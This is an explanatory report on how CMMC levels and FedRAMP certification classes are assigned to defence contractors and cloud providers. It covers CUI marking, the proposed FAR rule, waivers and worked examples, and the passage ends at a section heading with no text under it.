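# How risk tiers are assigned in CMMC and FedRAMP, who assigns them, and what an equivalent rule for frontier AI models would need

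## The two programmes and the decisions each one separates

Much of the sensitive information that the United States government relies on is stored on private companies' computers. Defence contractors keep engineering drawings and other technical data for the parts they make, and federal agencies store files and run everyday work on commercial cloud services. Two programmes address the security of these computers. The Department of Defense runs the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect unclassified government information. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, houses the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which provides a common assessment of cloud services for all federal agencies to use. Both programmes use tiers, which are ranks that set how strict the requirements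 are. A tier is supposed to reflect how much harm would follow if someone exposed, altered or destroyed the information.

The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, designed CMMC with four outcomes, two based on contractors' self-assessments and two on outside assessments. Since 13 July 2026, the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* has limited its officials to requiring the two self-assessed outcomes. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that this pause on outside assessments was still in effect on 18 November, when small contractors testified in Congress.

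### CMMC and defence contractors

The department buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Roughly three-quarters of those companies are small businesses. A company comes under CMMC when it processes, stores or transmits either of two kinds of information on its own systems. Federal contract information (FCI) is non-public information that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. CMMC also covers subcontractors who handle either kind, but not contractors who operate systems on the department's behalf.

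Most of the security requirements are older than CMMC. Since 2016 the government has required companies with FCI to meet 15 of them, and the department has required companies with CUI to meet 110. The department lacked a good way of knowing who complied and relied mostly on bidders' own statements. When the Department of Defense (2024) issued the rule that now governs the programme, its assessors had examined 357 entities, including the major prime contractors. In 2019 the department's Inspector General had found that contractors did not apply the CUI requirements consistently, and Congress then ordered a common framework.

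The department launched CMMC in 2020. Companies, especially small ones, complained about its complexity and cost, and in 2021 the department announced a simpler version, which became final in October 2024. Contracting officers began to require the self-assessed levels on 10 November 2025 (Morgan Lewis, *CMMC in Effect*, 2026). CMMC requires most companies to prove that they meet duties they already had.

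Under the acquisition rule in the Federal Register (2025), a contracting officer may not award a contract to a company without a current status at the required level or higher. The officer must check the company's status in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a departmental database, before the award. The same bar applies when the government exercises an option or extends the period of a contract.

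The cost also depends on the level. GAO found that the department's estimates for an assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on its type. Quotes that include preparation and repairs can be higher. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told the November hearing that getting through Level 2 would cost his firm almost $200,000, based on a quote that covered preparation, the outside assessor's fee and any repairs.

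### FedRAMP and cloud providers

FedRAMP applies to cloud providers that want to sell to federal agencies. A provider submits evidence about the security of its service, and any agency can then use that evidence instead of starting its own assessment from scratch. On the traditional route, Rev5, the provider had to hire a third-party assessor, assemble a package that could run to thousands of pages and find an agency willing to sponsor it, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). Providers often struggled to find a sponsor because the first agency to authorise a service took on a large share of the work.

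A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, lets providers apply directly to the programme and report on a set of "key security indicators" instead of working through a long list of specific controls. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x had left its pilot stage and that FedRAMP would stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

Each agency must grant its own authorization to operate, which is formal permission to put a system into use. FedRAMP does not grant that authorization or accept risk on any agency's behalf. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* states that far too many people inside and outside government took a "FedRAMP authorization" for a blanket acceptance of risk, and the programme now uses the word "certification" instead.

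A higher FedRAMP tier requires the provider to supply more evidence, and to keep supplying it for as long as the certification lasts. The agency generally pays a higher price but does not necessarily get a safer service. FedRAMP warns agencies that many providers with excellent security invest only in the lower tiers to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones.

### Four decisions and the people who take them

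Labels such as "Level 2" for a contract or "moderate" for a system combine four decisions. Suppose a machine shop bids to make an aircraft part from government drawings. Someone has to decide whether the drawings are public material, FCI or CUI. Someone has to decide which tier that information calls for. Other people wrote the list of security requirements for that tier long before the shop made its bid. Then someone has to check whether the shop meets those requirements.

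Any of these decisions can be wrong on its own. Witnesses at the November hearing said that inconsistent markings lead companies to secure an entire data package when only a small part of it needs protection. The mistake is in deciding what the information is, and a careful assessor cannot undo it later.

A correct list of requirements gave little protection when Logzone, a defence contractor, assessed its own compliance. The company gave itself a nearly perfect score, which a department audit found wildly inaccurate. It paid roughly $500,000 in June 2026 to settle the Justice Department's allegations, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026).

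In a defence contract, the programme office (the "program manager" or "requiring activity" in the rules) is the government office that needs the work and defines its requirements. The contracting officer has the legal authority to sign, change and end the contract. If Level 2 requires an outside assessment, the contractor hires a C3PAO, a private assessment organisation that works under an accreditation body called The Cyber AB. At Level 3, government employees in the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) carry out the assessment.

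FedRAMP has its own independent assessors, who examine the cloud service for the provider. The authorizing official, a senior official in the agency that wants to use the service, decides whether to accept the risk of using it.

| Decision | CMMC | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| What the information is | Defence officials, applying government-wide definitions | The agency that will use the cloud service |
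| Which tier it calls for | The programme office; the contracting officer puts its choice in the solicitation | The agency rates its own system; the provider chooses which class of certification to seek |
| Which requirements follow | The Department of Defense and the writers of federal purchasing rules, drawing on published standards | FedRAMP for the cloud service; the agency for its own system, including any extra controls |
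| Who checks them | The contractor, a C3PAO or DIBCAC, depending on the outcome the contract requires | Independent assessors and FedRAMP, or a sponsoring agency, review the service; the authorizing official decides whether it is good enough for the agency's use |

The programmes differ most over who chooses the tier. A defence contractor may earn a higher CMMC level than a contract demands, but it has no say in the minimum. A cloud provider chooses its own FedRAMP class, and FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* advises providers new to the programme to invest in the lowest class that meets their agency customers' requirements and suits their business. The agency separately assesses its own system, and the authorizing official has to determine whether the provider's class fits that assessment.

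### The CMMC levels and FedRAMP's tiers

The CMMC levels take their requirements from three documents. FAR clause 52.204-21, a standard contract clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the government-wide purchasing rules), lists basic safeguards for FCI. NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal standards body), covers how to protect CUI in systems outside the government. Its supplement, NIST SP 800-172, adds 35 requirements meant to resist advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-resourced attackers who get into a network and stay there. The Department of Defense selected 24 of those 35 for CMMC.

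| CMMC outcome | Information it is meant for | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (Self) | FCI | 15, from FAR clause 52.204-21 | The contractor, every year |
| Level 2 (Self) | CUI outside the defence categories | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor, every three years |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | Defence-related CUI | The same 110 | A C3PAO, every three years |
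| Level 3 (DIBCAC) | CUI tied to critical programmes or high-value assets | The same 110, and a further 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | DIBCAC, every three years, once the contractor holds Level 2 (C3PAO) |

Level 2 (Self) and Level 2 (C3PAO) contain the same 110 requirements and differ only in who assesses compliance. When the department suspended outside assessments in July 2026, it could therefore still hold contractors to all 110. In 2024, it had estimated that 8,350 medium and large entities would need a C3PAO assessment as a condition of award.

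The pass mark also varies by level. At Level 1 a contractor must meet all 15 requirements. At Level 2 it can receive conditional status with a score of at least 80 per cent if the rules allow the unmet requirements to be fixed later, and it must then fix them within 180 days. At every level the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. A false affirmation can expose it to a claim under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

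FedRAMP's original levels of low, moderate and high come from FIPS 199, a federal standard that rates the harm an agency would suffer from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Agencies still use these ratings for their own systems, but FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026 replaced them with certification classes for cloud services. The table below matches the old levels to the new classes, based on Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The last column shows where FedRAMP presumes each class is adequate.

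| Former FedRAMP level | Class since 2026 | Agency systems for which the evidence is usually adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Class B | Most low-impact systems, and some moderate or high ones with compensating controls |
| Moderate | Class C | Most low- or moderate-impact systems, and some high ones with compensating controls |
| High | Class D | Most systems at any impact level |

Compensating controls are safeguards the agency adds to make up for what the service lacks. Class A is an entry tier below these classes, for pilots and uses with very little risk, such as processing public information.

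FedRAMP has not been entirely consistent about how closely the old and new names correspond. In a July notice to providers, FedRAMP (2026) wrote that Class C "replaces the FedRAMP Moderate impact level", while its guidance to agencies warns against treating the classes as one-for-one replacements. The guidance is the safer reading, because an impact level describes what could happen to the agency if something went wrong in its system, while a class describes how much information the provider has committed to supplying about its service. An agency can therefore run a Class B service inside a moderate-impact system if it can justify this.

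A defence contractor that keeps CUI in a commercial cloud must confirm that the service meets FedRAMP's moderate baseline or an equivalent, so a single contract can bring the contractor's own network under CMMC and its cloud supplier under FedRAMP's standards. However, CMMC Levels 1 to 3 do not correspond to FedRAMP's low, moderate and high ratings, because CMMC's levels depend on the kind of information a contractor holds, whereas an agency's impact rating also takes account of what would happen if a system stopped working.

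FedRAMP already certifies AI products on these terms. Perplexity, an AI search company, earned the first Class C certification that fully complies with the 2026 rules, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, and OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a Class C certification from the pilot. Those classes describe the security evidence the companies supply about their cloud services, not what the underlying models can do.

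## Deciding what information a defence contract involves

Before a programme office can choose a CMMC level, someone has to work out what information the contractor will hold. If officials mark harmless data as CUI, a supplier may have to meet 110 security requirements instead of 15. If they leave a sensitive drawing unmarked, the supplier may protect it no better than it protects a delivery schedule. The categories are older than CMMC, and according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the programme does not change the definition of CUI or the rules for safeguarding it.

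### Federal contract information

The full definition of FCI, in FAR clause 52.204-21, covers only non-public information under contracts to develop or deliver a product or service. It excludes information the government has made public, for example on a website, and simple transactional information, such as the details needed to process a payment.

This definition does not depend on how sensitive the information is, so an unpublished delivery schedule can be FCI even if a thief would gain very little from it. Officials do not have to mark FCI, so a company has to recognise it from the definition.

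### CUI and the law behind it

Agencies used to put their own labels on sensitive unclassified documents, such as "sensitive but unclassified" or "for official use only". According to a procurement lawyer quoted in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026), the present system dates from 2010, when officials realised that they could not set consistent requirements while agencies used so many different terms. Executive Order 13556 replaced those terms with a single label, controlled unclassified information (CUI). The National Archives then wrote the detailed regulation, 32 CFR Part 2002, which the Department of Defense applies through DoD Instruction 5200.48.

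CUI must have a basis in law, regulation or government-wide policy. It must also be information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses for the government or on its behalf. Classified information is not CUI. The definition also excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an executive agency nor was created for one. A firm's designs are therefore not CUI, however valuable, if the firm paid for them itself and did not make them for the government.

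Officials neglect the legal basis more often than any other part of the definition. A document is CUI only if a specific law, regulation or policy covers it, so an official cannot label it CUI just because it looks sensitive. Under the executive order, an official who has significant doubt should not apply the label.

### The CUI Registry and the Defense grouping

The National Archives keeps a public list, the CUI Registry, of every category that has such a basis. It has more than 100 categories, including military technical data, taxpayer records and the locations of archaeological sites. Each entry gives the legal authority behind the category, so anyone who doubts a CUI mark can look up what is supposed to justify it.

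The registry sorts its categories into groupings by subject. CMMC uses one of them, the Defense Organizational Index Grouping, to separate self-assessment from outside certification at Level 2. In 2025 that grouping held five categories:

- Controlled technical information, which is technical data with a military or space application whose distribution the department restricts.
- DoD critical infrastructure security information, which could reveal weaknesses in facilities and systems that the department depends on.
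- Naval nuclear propulsion information, about the reactors that drive warships and the equipment around them.
- Privileged safety information, such as what witnesses tell accident investigators in confidence.
- Unclassified controlled nuclear information (defence), about how the department protects its nuclear material and facilities.

Many sensitive kinds of information fall outside the grouping. The registry lists personal records, tax data, law enforcement files and companies' confidential business information in other parts, along with the bids and evaluations that officials handle when they choose a contractor.

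Export-controlled information is also outside the Defense grouping, even though much of it concerns weapons. The registry lists it in a separate Export Control grouping. However, a document can belong to more than one category. A drawing of a missile part may be both export-controlled and controlled technical information, a category in the Defense grouping. A company therefore cannot tell from an export warning alone whether a drawing counts as defence-related CUI.

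### Who marks the information

Instruction 5200.48 requires the person who creates a document to decide at the time whether it falls into a CUI category, and to mark it if it does. The mark is normally the letters "CUI" at the top and bottom of the page, with a block on the first page that names the responsible office and the category. When the department gives information to a contractor, it must identify any CUI through the contract and mark the material.

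The government-wide regulation requires people to protect CUI even if somebody else forgot to label it. A holder who thinks that a mark is wrong, or that unmarked material is CUI, should tell the agency that supplied it. While the agency considers a challenge to a mark, the holder should keep following that mark. The department tells contractors that an encrypted copy of CUI remains CUI until someone formally removes the control.

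Prime contractors, which contract directly with the government, also have to work out whether their subcontractors will handle CUI. Defence purchasing rules direct prime contractors to consult the contracting officer when they are unsure, as the lawyer Kate Growley pointed out in Federal News Network's *CMMC review* (2026). A subcontractor has no contracting officer to ask because its contract is with another company. MeriTalk reported that Allison Giddens, co-owner of the Georgia manufacturer Win-Tech, asked at the November hearing for a way for subcontractors to put such questions directly to the government and get an answer by a set deadline.

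### A drawing of a valve

Suppose a machine shop is bidding to make a valve and has an engineering drawing that gives the valve's dimensions, materials and tolerances. The shop can tell very little from the drawing's appearance about whether it is public, FCI or CUI, because almost identical drawings could fall into any of the three categories.

The shop should first ask where the drawing came from. If its own engineers designed the valve for its commercial catalogue, the drawing is neither FCI nor CUI while it stays in the shop's files, although export law may still restrict who can see it. If the government supplied the drawing under the contract and has not released it to the public, the drawing is at least FCI.

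The remaining question is whether a law, regulation or government-wide policy restricts the drawing. The valve's purpose often matters. The department also puts a distribution statement on its technical documents, a line setting out who may receive them. Distribution Statement A means that the department has approved the document for public release. Statements B to F limit it to narrower audiences, so finding one of them on the drawing is a strong sign that it is controlled technical information.

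| The drawing | What it is |
|---|---|
| The shop's own design for a valve it sells commercially | Neither FCI nor CUI in the shop's own files |
| A standard valve, in a drawing that the government has published | Public information |
| A valve for the drinking-water supply in a barracks, in an unpublished drawing that no law or policy restricts | FCI |
| A fuel valve for a fighter aircraft, in a drawing with a restricted distribution statement | CUI: controlled technical information, in the Defense grouping |
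| A valve for a submarine's reactor plant, in an unclassified drawing | CUI: naval nuclear propulsion information, in the Defense grouping |

The shop then creates its own information, such as instructions for its cutting machines and measurements of the finished valve. For the fighter valve, those files may repeat the controlled dimensions. Michael Lowell, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told Federal News Network that a contractor may receive little or no marked CUI from the department and still create some while doing the work. If the contract does not describe which kinds of information count as CUI, the contractor has to decide whether its own drawings and reports do.

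Suppose the shop sends the valve to another company for heat treatment. Giddens told the hearing that engineering drawings "can't be neatly separated or redacted" without losing critical manufacturing details. The heat-treatment company therefore receives the CUI and must protect it, even though it performs only one step of the work.

### How marking goes wrong

The Department of Defense asked for comments on CMMC in July 2026 as part of the review that followed its suspension of outside assessments. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. The Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the Small Business Administration, told the department that small businesses raised uncertainty about CUI more often than any other concern. It added that defence officials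 had in some cases treated publicly available information as CUI.

Some over-marking is habit. Alex Major, a lawyer at McCarter & English, described defence officials who put a CUI mark in the header or footer of every email, whatever it contains, and who cannot always name the law or regulation that the mark depends on. Under the definition, a message with no such basis is not CUI, but a contractor that receives it cannot safely ignore the mark.

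Officials can also over-designate by putting CUI security terms in contracts that don't need them. Universities do a great deal of defence research that involves no CUI, often in buildings they share with students and foreign collaborators. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, urged the department to keep these terms out of contracts that neither contain CUI nor can reasonably be expected to produce it (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). It also asked for better training for programme and contracting officers.

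Contractors add to the problem. The Office of Advocacy found that a company that cannot tell which files are CUI will generally protect all of them. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a coalition of commercial technology companies, complained that prime contractors demand Level 2 from every subcontractor because they fear an audit, even from machine shops that make ordinary commercial products and never handle CUI.

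Most of these accounts come from people who bear the cost of over-marking and have an obvious interest in a narrower programme. The evidence that the marks are unreliable is better. Federal News Network reported that several audits, including one by the department's Inspector General in 2026, have found pervasive failures to mark CUI properly. The office of the department's Chief Information Officer, which runs CMMC, has also acknowledged the complaint. Its officials wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted by Harper, that both industry and defence leaders had identified marking as a primary operational challenge for the supply chain.

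Officials also sometimes fail to mark critical data, and this under-marking is harder to measure. A company that receives an unmarked drawing saves money and may never learn that the mark was missing, so it has little reason to write to the department about it. The responses are therefore good evidence that over-marking is common and expensive, but not that it is more common than under-marking. Each case of under-marking may also do more harm, because the drawing ends up on a system that meets only the basic requirements for FCI.

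### What the task force and the witnesses proposed

The department's CMMC Reform Task Force outlined short- and medium-term steps in October 2026, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The steps included better CUI marking and clearer explanations of which systems need protection, as the security company Hive Systems relayed in *CMMC Pause*. These were options for the department to consider, and it had not approved them. Lyndon Lattie of SmartCert told the November hearing that the task force had found that clearer marking had "the greatest potential to narrow the number of companies subject to these costs".

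Better marking would spare companies that have no CUI, but those that do have it would still need to protect it. Correct marking would also not reduce the cost of software licences, specialised systems and documentation, which Hive Systems notes that respondents also frequently cited. The department's internal summaries covered 997 of the responses, 509 of them from the defence industry.

Respondents to the department also recommended mandatory portion marking, or labelling each paragraph or figure separately instead of the whole document. This would help with a 40-page report in which only two paragraphs contain CUI, because the author could move those paragraphs into an annex and send the rest freely. It would help much less with the valve drawing, because the supplier needs the controlled dimensions.

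Changing how suppliers access drawings may be more useful. Lattie and Dave Dimlich, president of the technology reseller SD3IT, proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work with sensitive files without building separate systems to store them. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, suggested different requirements for companies that store CUI themselves and those that only view it inside a prime contractor's certified system. Giddens agreed that shared environments could reduce what companies keep after bidding, but pointed out that machinists would still need printed drawings on the shop floor.

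The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, recommended that the department periodically review the marks on older documents and confirm that companies need not protect material that no authorised official properly designated. Sandeep Kathuria, a lawyer at Saul Ewing, argued for a new executive order to consolidate the categories. Fewer categories would make the registry easier to use, but they would not stop officials who put "CUI" at the foot of every email without consulting the registry.

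### The case for marking broadly

There are good reasons to mark information generously. GAO cites a 2025 report in which US intelligence agencies said that foreign governments were targeting defence companies to obtain it. An attacker can also combine details that look harmless separately. For example, several hundred drawings from a dozen suppliers may reveal a good deal about an aircraft, even though a single drawing of a bracket reveals little.

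An unnecessary mark is also easier to correct than a missing one. The department can remove the mark later, although the contractor will have spent money in the meantime, but it cannot recover a drawing that a foreign intelligence service has copied. An official who has to decide quickly, without knowing everything an adversary already has, might reasonably err toward marking.

However, this argument leaves out that suppliers bear almost all the cost of a mark. The officials who add marks bear almost none of it, so they have little reason to stop when extra marks no longer improve security. Some suppliers may leave defence work. Giddens warned that if specialist firms such as heat treaters cannot meet the requirements, the department risks losing manufacturing capabilities that are already scarce.

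Over-marking can also weaken protection. The National Defense Industrial Association told the task force that inconsistent and inaccurate marks had led to "decreased security for all parties" as well as higher costs. This is plausible, because people who see the same warning on trivial and sensitive documents will eventually stop reading it, and a small company that has to secure everything has less to spend on the files that matter. Caution is a good reason to protect a doubtful document for a few days while someone with authority decides, but a poor reason to leave it marked for years without a decision.

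### The proposed government-wide rule

A pending change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation would require agencies to decide earlier, and in writing, what information a contract involves. The first version, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation Controlled Unclassified Information* (2025), acknowledges that the government has had a CUI programme since 2010 but no standard way to tell contractors which information it covers. The FAR Council, which writes the government-wide purchasing rules, published a revised version on 23 June 2026 and took comments until 23 July.

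Under the proposal, the buying agency would complete a standard form (provisionally called Standard Form XXX) for each procurement that involves CUI. According to Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework As Part Of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), the agency would indicate whether it expects the contractor to handle CUI, whether the CUI will be in a government-controlled facility, what the contractor must mark, and whether the enhanced requirements of NIST SP 800-172 apply. The completed form would become part of the solicitation and then of the contract. Purchases of commercially available off-the-shelf items would be exempt.

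The machine shop would then learn that the valve drawings contain CUI before it prices the job. In a similar but more detailed request, the Office of Advocacy had asked the department to identify the expected categories, markings, data flows and systems before imposing any CMMC requirement, so that no small business had to price a security system around "an undefined category of information". The form would also give contractors a chance to ask what kind of CUI an agency plans to send, which Major said he had been encouraging his clients to do for some time.

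Contractors would have to protect only the CUI that the form identifies, with one exception. A contractor that discovers information it believes may be CUI would have to notify the government within 72 hours and protect the information until the government decides whether it is CUI, according to Mondaq's *Last Call* (2026). Bidders would have a similar duty for unmarked or mismarked information in a solicitation. This temporary caution makes sense, but it depends on a contractor recognising CUI that an official has missed. EDUCAUSE asked the council for objective indicators of what counts as "clear evidence" that a mark is missing or wrong.

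The council relaxed the rule after the first round of comments. The 2025 version would have given contractors only eight hours to report potential CUI that was not on the form, and would have required the same CUI training for everyone. The council also deleted a clause that would have required contractors to report any CUI they found under contracts that were not supposed to involve it, as the National Law Review's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* (2026) explains. The deletion spares many companies a duty they would rarely have to act on. But if an agency wrongly decides that a contract involves no CUI, the contract will lack the new reporting duty, which could have helped correct the mistake.

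Some security rules would still differ under the proposal. It calls for Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, while CMMC still assesses companies against Revision 2, and the department has said only that it will adopt Revision 3 through future rulemaking.

The rule was still a proposal in early October 2026. Lawyers who spoke to Starks expected the final version perhaps by the end of the year, and probably no later than the end of President Trump's term. Until it takes effect, a defence contractor has to rely on the markings on its documents, the terms of its contract and whatever answers it can get from the contracting officer.

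## Choosing the CMMC level for a contract

Once officials know what information a contract will involve, the programme office decides which CMMC level bidders must hold. The regulation gives the office broad discretion, but a Department of Defense memorandum of January 2025 narrowed it by setting a minimum level for each kind of information. The department designed the process around all four CMMC outcomes, but since July 2026 offices may use only the two self-assessed ones.

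### The discretion in 32 CFR 170.5

Under 32 CFR 170.5 (eCFR, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, 2024), "program managers and requiring activities" choose the CMMC status for a contract. The status combines a level with a type of assessment, so it determines both which requirements the contractor must meet and who will check them.

The section lists five factors for the office to consider:

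- The criticality of the military capability that the contract supports. A submarine's reactor matters more than a dishwasher in a mess hall.
- The type of acquisition programme or technology. A new weapon usually has more secrets left to lose than a truck that the army has driven for 30 years.
- The threat of losing the FCI or CUI that the government will share or the contractor will generate.
- The impact if somebody exploits weaknesses in the contractor's security.
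- Other relevant policies and factors, including guidance from the Milestone Decision Authority, the official who decides whether an acquisition programme may move to its next stage.

These factors go well beyond the type of information, and the list is open-ended. They amount to a basic risk assessment, since the same regulation defines risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. However, section 170.5 gives no weights or thresholds, so an office that considers its programme critical but the threat low has to decide for itself how to weigh those two judgments.

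Section 170.3 describes the same decision much more narrowly. Under that section, the office selects the status "based upon the type of information, FCI or CUI". Read literally, that test could only separate Level 1 from the three statuses above it, which all involve CUI. Offices needed further guidance to choose among those three.

The contracting officer does not make the initial choice of CMMC level. In *How Will DoW Determine Which Level of CMMC Applies to My Agreement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025), lawyers at Covington infer from this that offices will settle the level early in a procurement. Settling it early is sensible because the level affects who can bid. The programme office should also know better than the contracting officer what the product does and who might want to steal its design.

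A company that disagrees with the level chosen for a contract has little recourse under the CMMC regulation. Under section 170.1, the programme creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the government.

A contract needs no CMMC level if it is exclusively for commercially available off-the-shelf items, or if its value is at or below the micro-purchase threshold, a limit for small purchases that officials can make with little paperwork.

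The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) exempts companies from third-party assessment if they handle CUI only in hard copy, because of the "lesser risk". They must still protect the paper. Before a company scans a drawing, photographs it or types its dimensions into a computer, the computer system must satisfy the applicable CMMC assessment requirement.

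### The January 2025 memorandum

The department issued the memorandum on 15 January 2025, just before President Trump took office, and published it the following month. It explains how to choose a level and how to waive assessments. Programme offices are also supposed to follow it for grants and other agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. In November 2025 the Covington lawyers were unsure whether the new leadership would insist on this, since the administration wanted faster and more flexible purchasing.

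The guide works in four steps:

1. The office determines whether the contractor or any subcontractor will process, store or transmit CUI on its own systems. If they will handle only FCI, the outcome is Level 1 (Self).
2. If they will handle CUI, the office looks up its categories in the CUI Registry. If every category is outside the Defense grouping, the minimum is Level 2 (Self).
3. If any category is inside the Defense grouping, the minimum is Level 2 (C3PAO).
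4. The office considers whether the CUI needs enhanced protection. If it does, the outcome is Level 3 (DIBCAC).

Steps 2 and 3 set minimums. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Level Determination*, a short slide deck on the process, warns that information may need a higher level than its category suggests, and that CUI meeting several criteria takes the highest applicable level. If a company will hold 10,000 personnel files and one restricted drawing of a fighter's fuel valve on the same system, the drawing determines the minimum level for that system.

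An office can also require outside certification for CUI that is not in the Defense grouping. The memorandum allows this "if there is high risk to the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of the CUI", according to Crowell & Moring's *An Un[waiver]ing Commitment to CMMC* (2025). The programme manager judges whether the risk is high. The broad factors in section 170.5 matter most here, because an office can cite a critical mission or a determined adversary as its reason for requiring certification.

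The guidance describes no similar step up from Level 1. In September 2025, the Department of War told contractors that a company without CUI does not need an independent assessment. So although section 170.5 mentions the threat of losing FCI, an office worried about an unpublished delivery schedule has no obvious way to address this through CMMC without first establishing that some law, regulation or policy makes the schedule CUI.

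### The criteria for Level 3

Section 170.5 generally reserves Level 3 for the department's "most critical programs and technologies". The memorandum narrows this slightly, calling for enhanced protection of "mission critical or unique technologies and programs" that involve one of three circumstances, according to *CMMC Level and Assessment Requirements for Defense Contractors*, a guide from the security consultancy TrustedSec (Camejo, 2025).

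The first is CUI associated with "a breakthrough, unique, and/or advanced technology". A rival that steals the design of a new kind of sensor may save years of research and learn how to defeat the sensor. The theft does much less damage if the technology is old and other countries already have something similar.

An office can also require Level 3 because of "significant aggregation or compilation of CUI in a single information system or IT environment". The company that assembles an aircraft, for example, may hold drawings from every supplier, along with test results and maintenance records, so an attacker who gets into its network can learn how the parts work together.

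The remaining criterion is ubiquity, which applies when an attack on one system "would result in widespread vulnerability across DoD". Suppose a company maintains the software for a radio that the army, navy and air force all use. Its files might contain nothing remarkable about any single radio, but someone who stole them and found a flaw in the software could use it against all three services.

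Aggregation and ubiquity both depend on things that a programme office may not be able to see. The office knows what its own contract will put on the winner's network, so it can spot the aggregation that contract creates. But it has to set the level before it knows which company will win, and it may not know that the same company already holds similar drawings for five other offices, so it could easily miss a collection that builds up over several contracts.

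### Waivers

An office that wants to require less assessment than the minimum needs a waiver. Only the programme manager or requiring activity can request one, so a contractor cannot apply directly. The request goes through the chief information officer of the relevant military service or defence agency to its acquisition executive, the senior official in charge of its purchasing. That executive or a delegate decides. For programmes that the department's top acquisition official oversees, the office must also coordinate with the department's Chief Information Officer.

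The executive can waive the assessment for one procurement or a class of procurements. A class waiver must have a planned expiry date and explain how later solicitations will reinstate the certification requirement. Under section 170.3, the department must grant any waiver before it issues the solicitation.

A waiver removes the CMMC assessment, but the contractor must still meet every security requirement that applies to its information, including any enhanced ones in its contract. Inside Government Contracts notes that a waiver makes one practical difference, because the older contract clause on CUI is more lenient about plans to fix security gaps later. CMMC gives a company 180 days to close them, whereas NIST SP 800-171 has no explicit time limit.

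The memorandum allows waivers of outside assessments only in "rare circumstances". Crowell & Moring give the example of an office that wants competition from companies outside the traditional defence industry. Waivers are not appropriate for cleared defence contractors (companies the government has approved to hold classified information) or, at Level 3, for work that requires access to both classified and unclassified defence information.

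Accounts of the memorandum differ slightly on waivers for self-assessments. Crowell & Moring consider them unlikely, while Snodgrass (2025), in *CMMC Update*, tells contractors that there are none. An office would have little reason to request one anyway, because self-assessment is the cheapest form of checking and does not require the contractor to wait for an outside assessor.

Offices are most likely to want a waiver for companies new to defence work, and the department knows least about the security of those companies. Under the memorandum, programme managers are to "carefully weigh the risk of potential loss of CUI associated with mission critical capabilities". After a waiver, the department has the company's promise to protect the information, but no CMMC result to show whether the company can.

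Every quarter, the Chief Information Officer and the under secretaries for acquisition, intelligence and research receive a report listing the contracts awarded under a waiver of the required assessment. The report also identifies the kinds of product involved, which could show that a market has too few certified suppliers. The department stopped granting waivers when it suspended outside assessments.

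### Four sample contracts

Suppose the department wants to award the four contracts below, with all four CMMC outcomes available.

| Contract | What the contractor would hold | The fact that decides the level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing linen for a military hospital | Unpublished collection times and quantities | The contractor gets FCI but no CUI | Level 1 (Self) |
| Processing personnel records for a defence agency | Employees' addresses, pay and work histories | The records are CUI, but their category is outside the Defense grouping | Level 2 (Self) |
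| Making a fuel valve for a fighter aircraft | Drawings with a restricted distribution statement | Controlled technical information is in the Defense grouping | Level 2 (C3PAO) |
| Combining the design data for a new fighter from all its suppliers | Drawings and test results for the whole aircraft | One system would bring together a large amount of CUI about an advanced technology | Level 3 (DIBCAC) |

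A laundry that washes linen for a military hospital would need only CMMC Level 1, however important the hospital was, because the level depends on the information the laundry holds. It would need Level 2 if the hospital started sending it patients' names and medical details to help sort the linen. The hospital could avoid this by labelling the bags with numbers instead of names, which would cost less than securing the laundry's computers. Programme offices can withhold sensitive information from a contractor in this way more often than the rules suggest.

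The office has a choice to make on the personnel contract. Ordinary pay records call for a self-assessment. If the records identify people in special operations units, the office could reasonably judge the risk to their confidentiality to be high and require a C3PAO assessment. Another office might require only the minimum, a self-assessment, for the same records because their category is outside the Defense grouping.

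The restricted drawing sets the minimum CMMC level for the valve contract before anyone considers how useful the valve would be to an enemy. The shop could avoid a third-party assessment by working only from paper, but a modern shop would probably have to enter the controlled dimensions into the computers that guide its cutting tools.

The valve maker and the company that combines the design data both hold controlled technical information, and the registry puts it in the same category. The programme office has to recognise for itself that a break-in at the valve maker would expose the design of a valve, while one at the other company would expose the design of an entire aircraft.

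### The department's forecast

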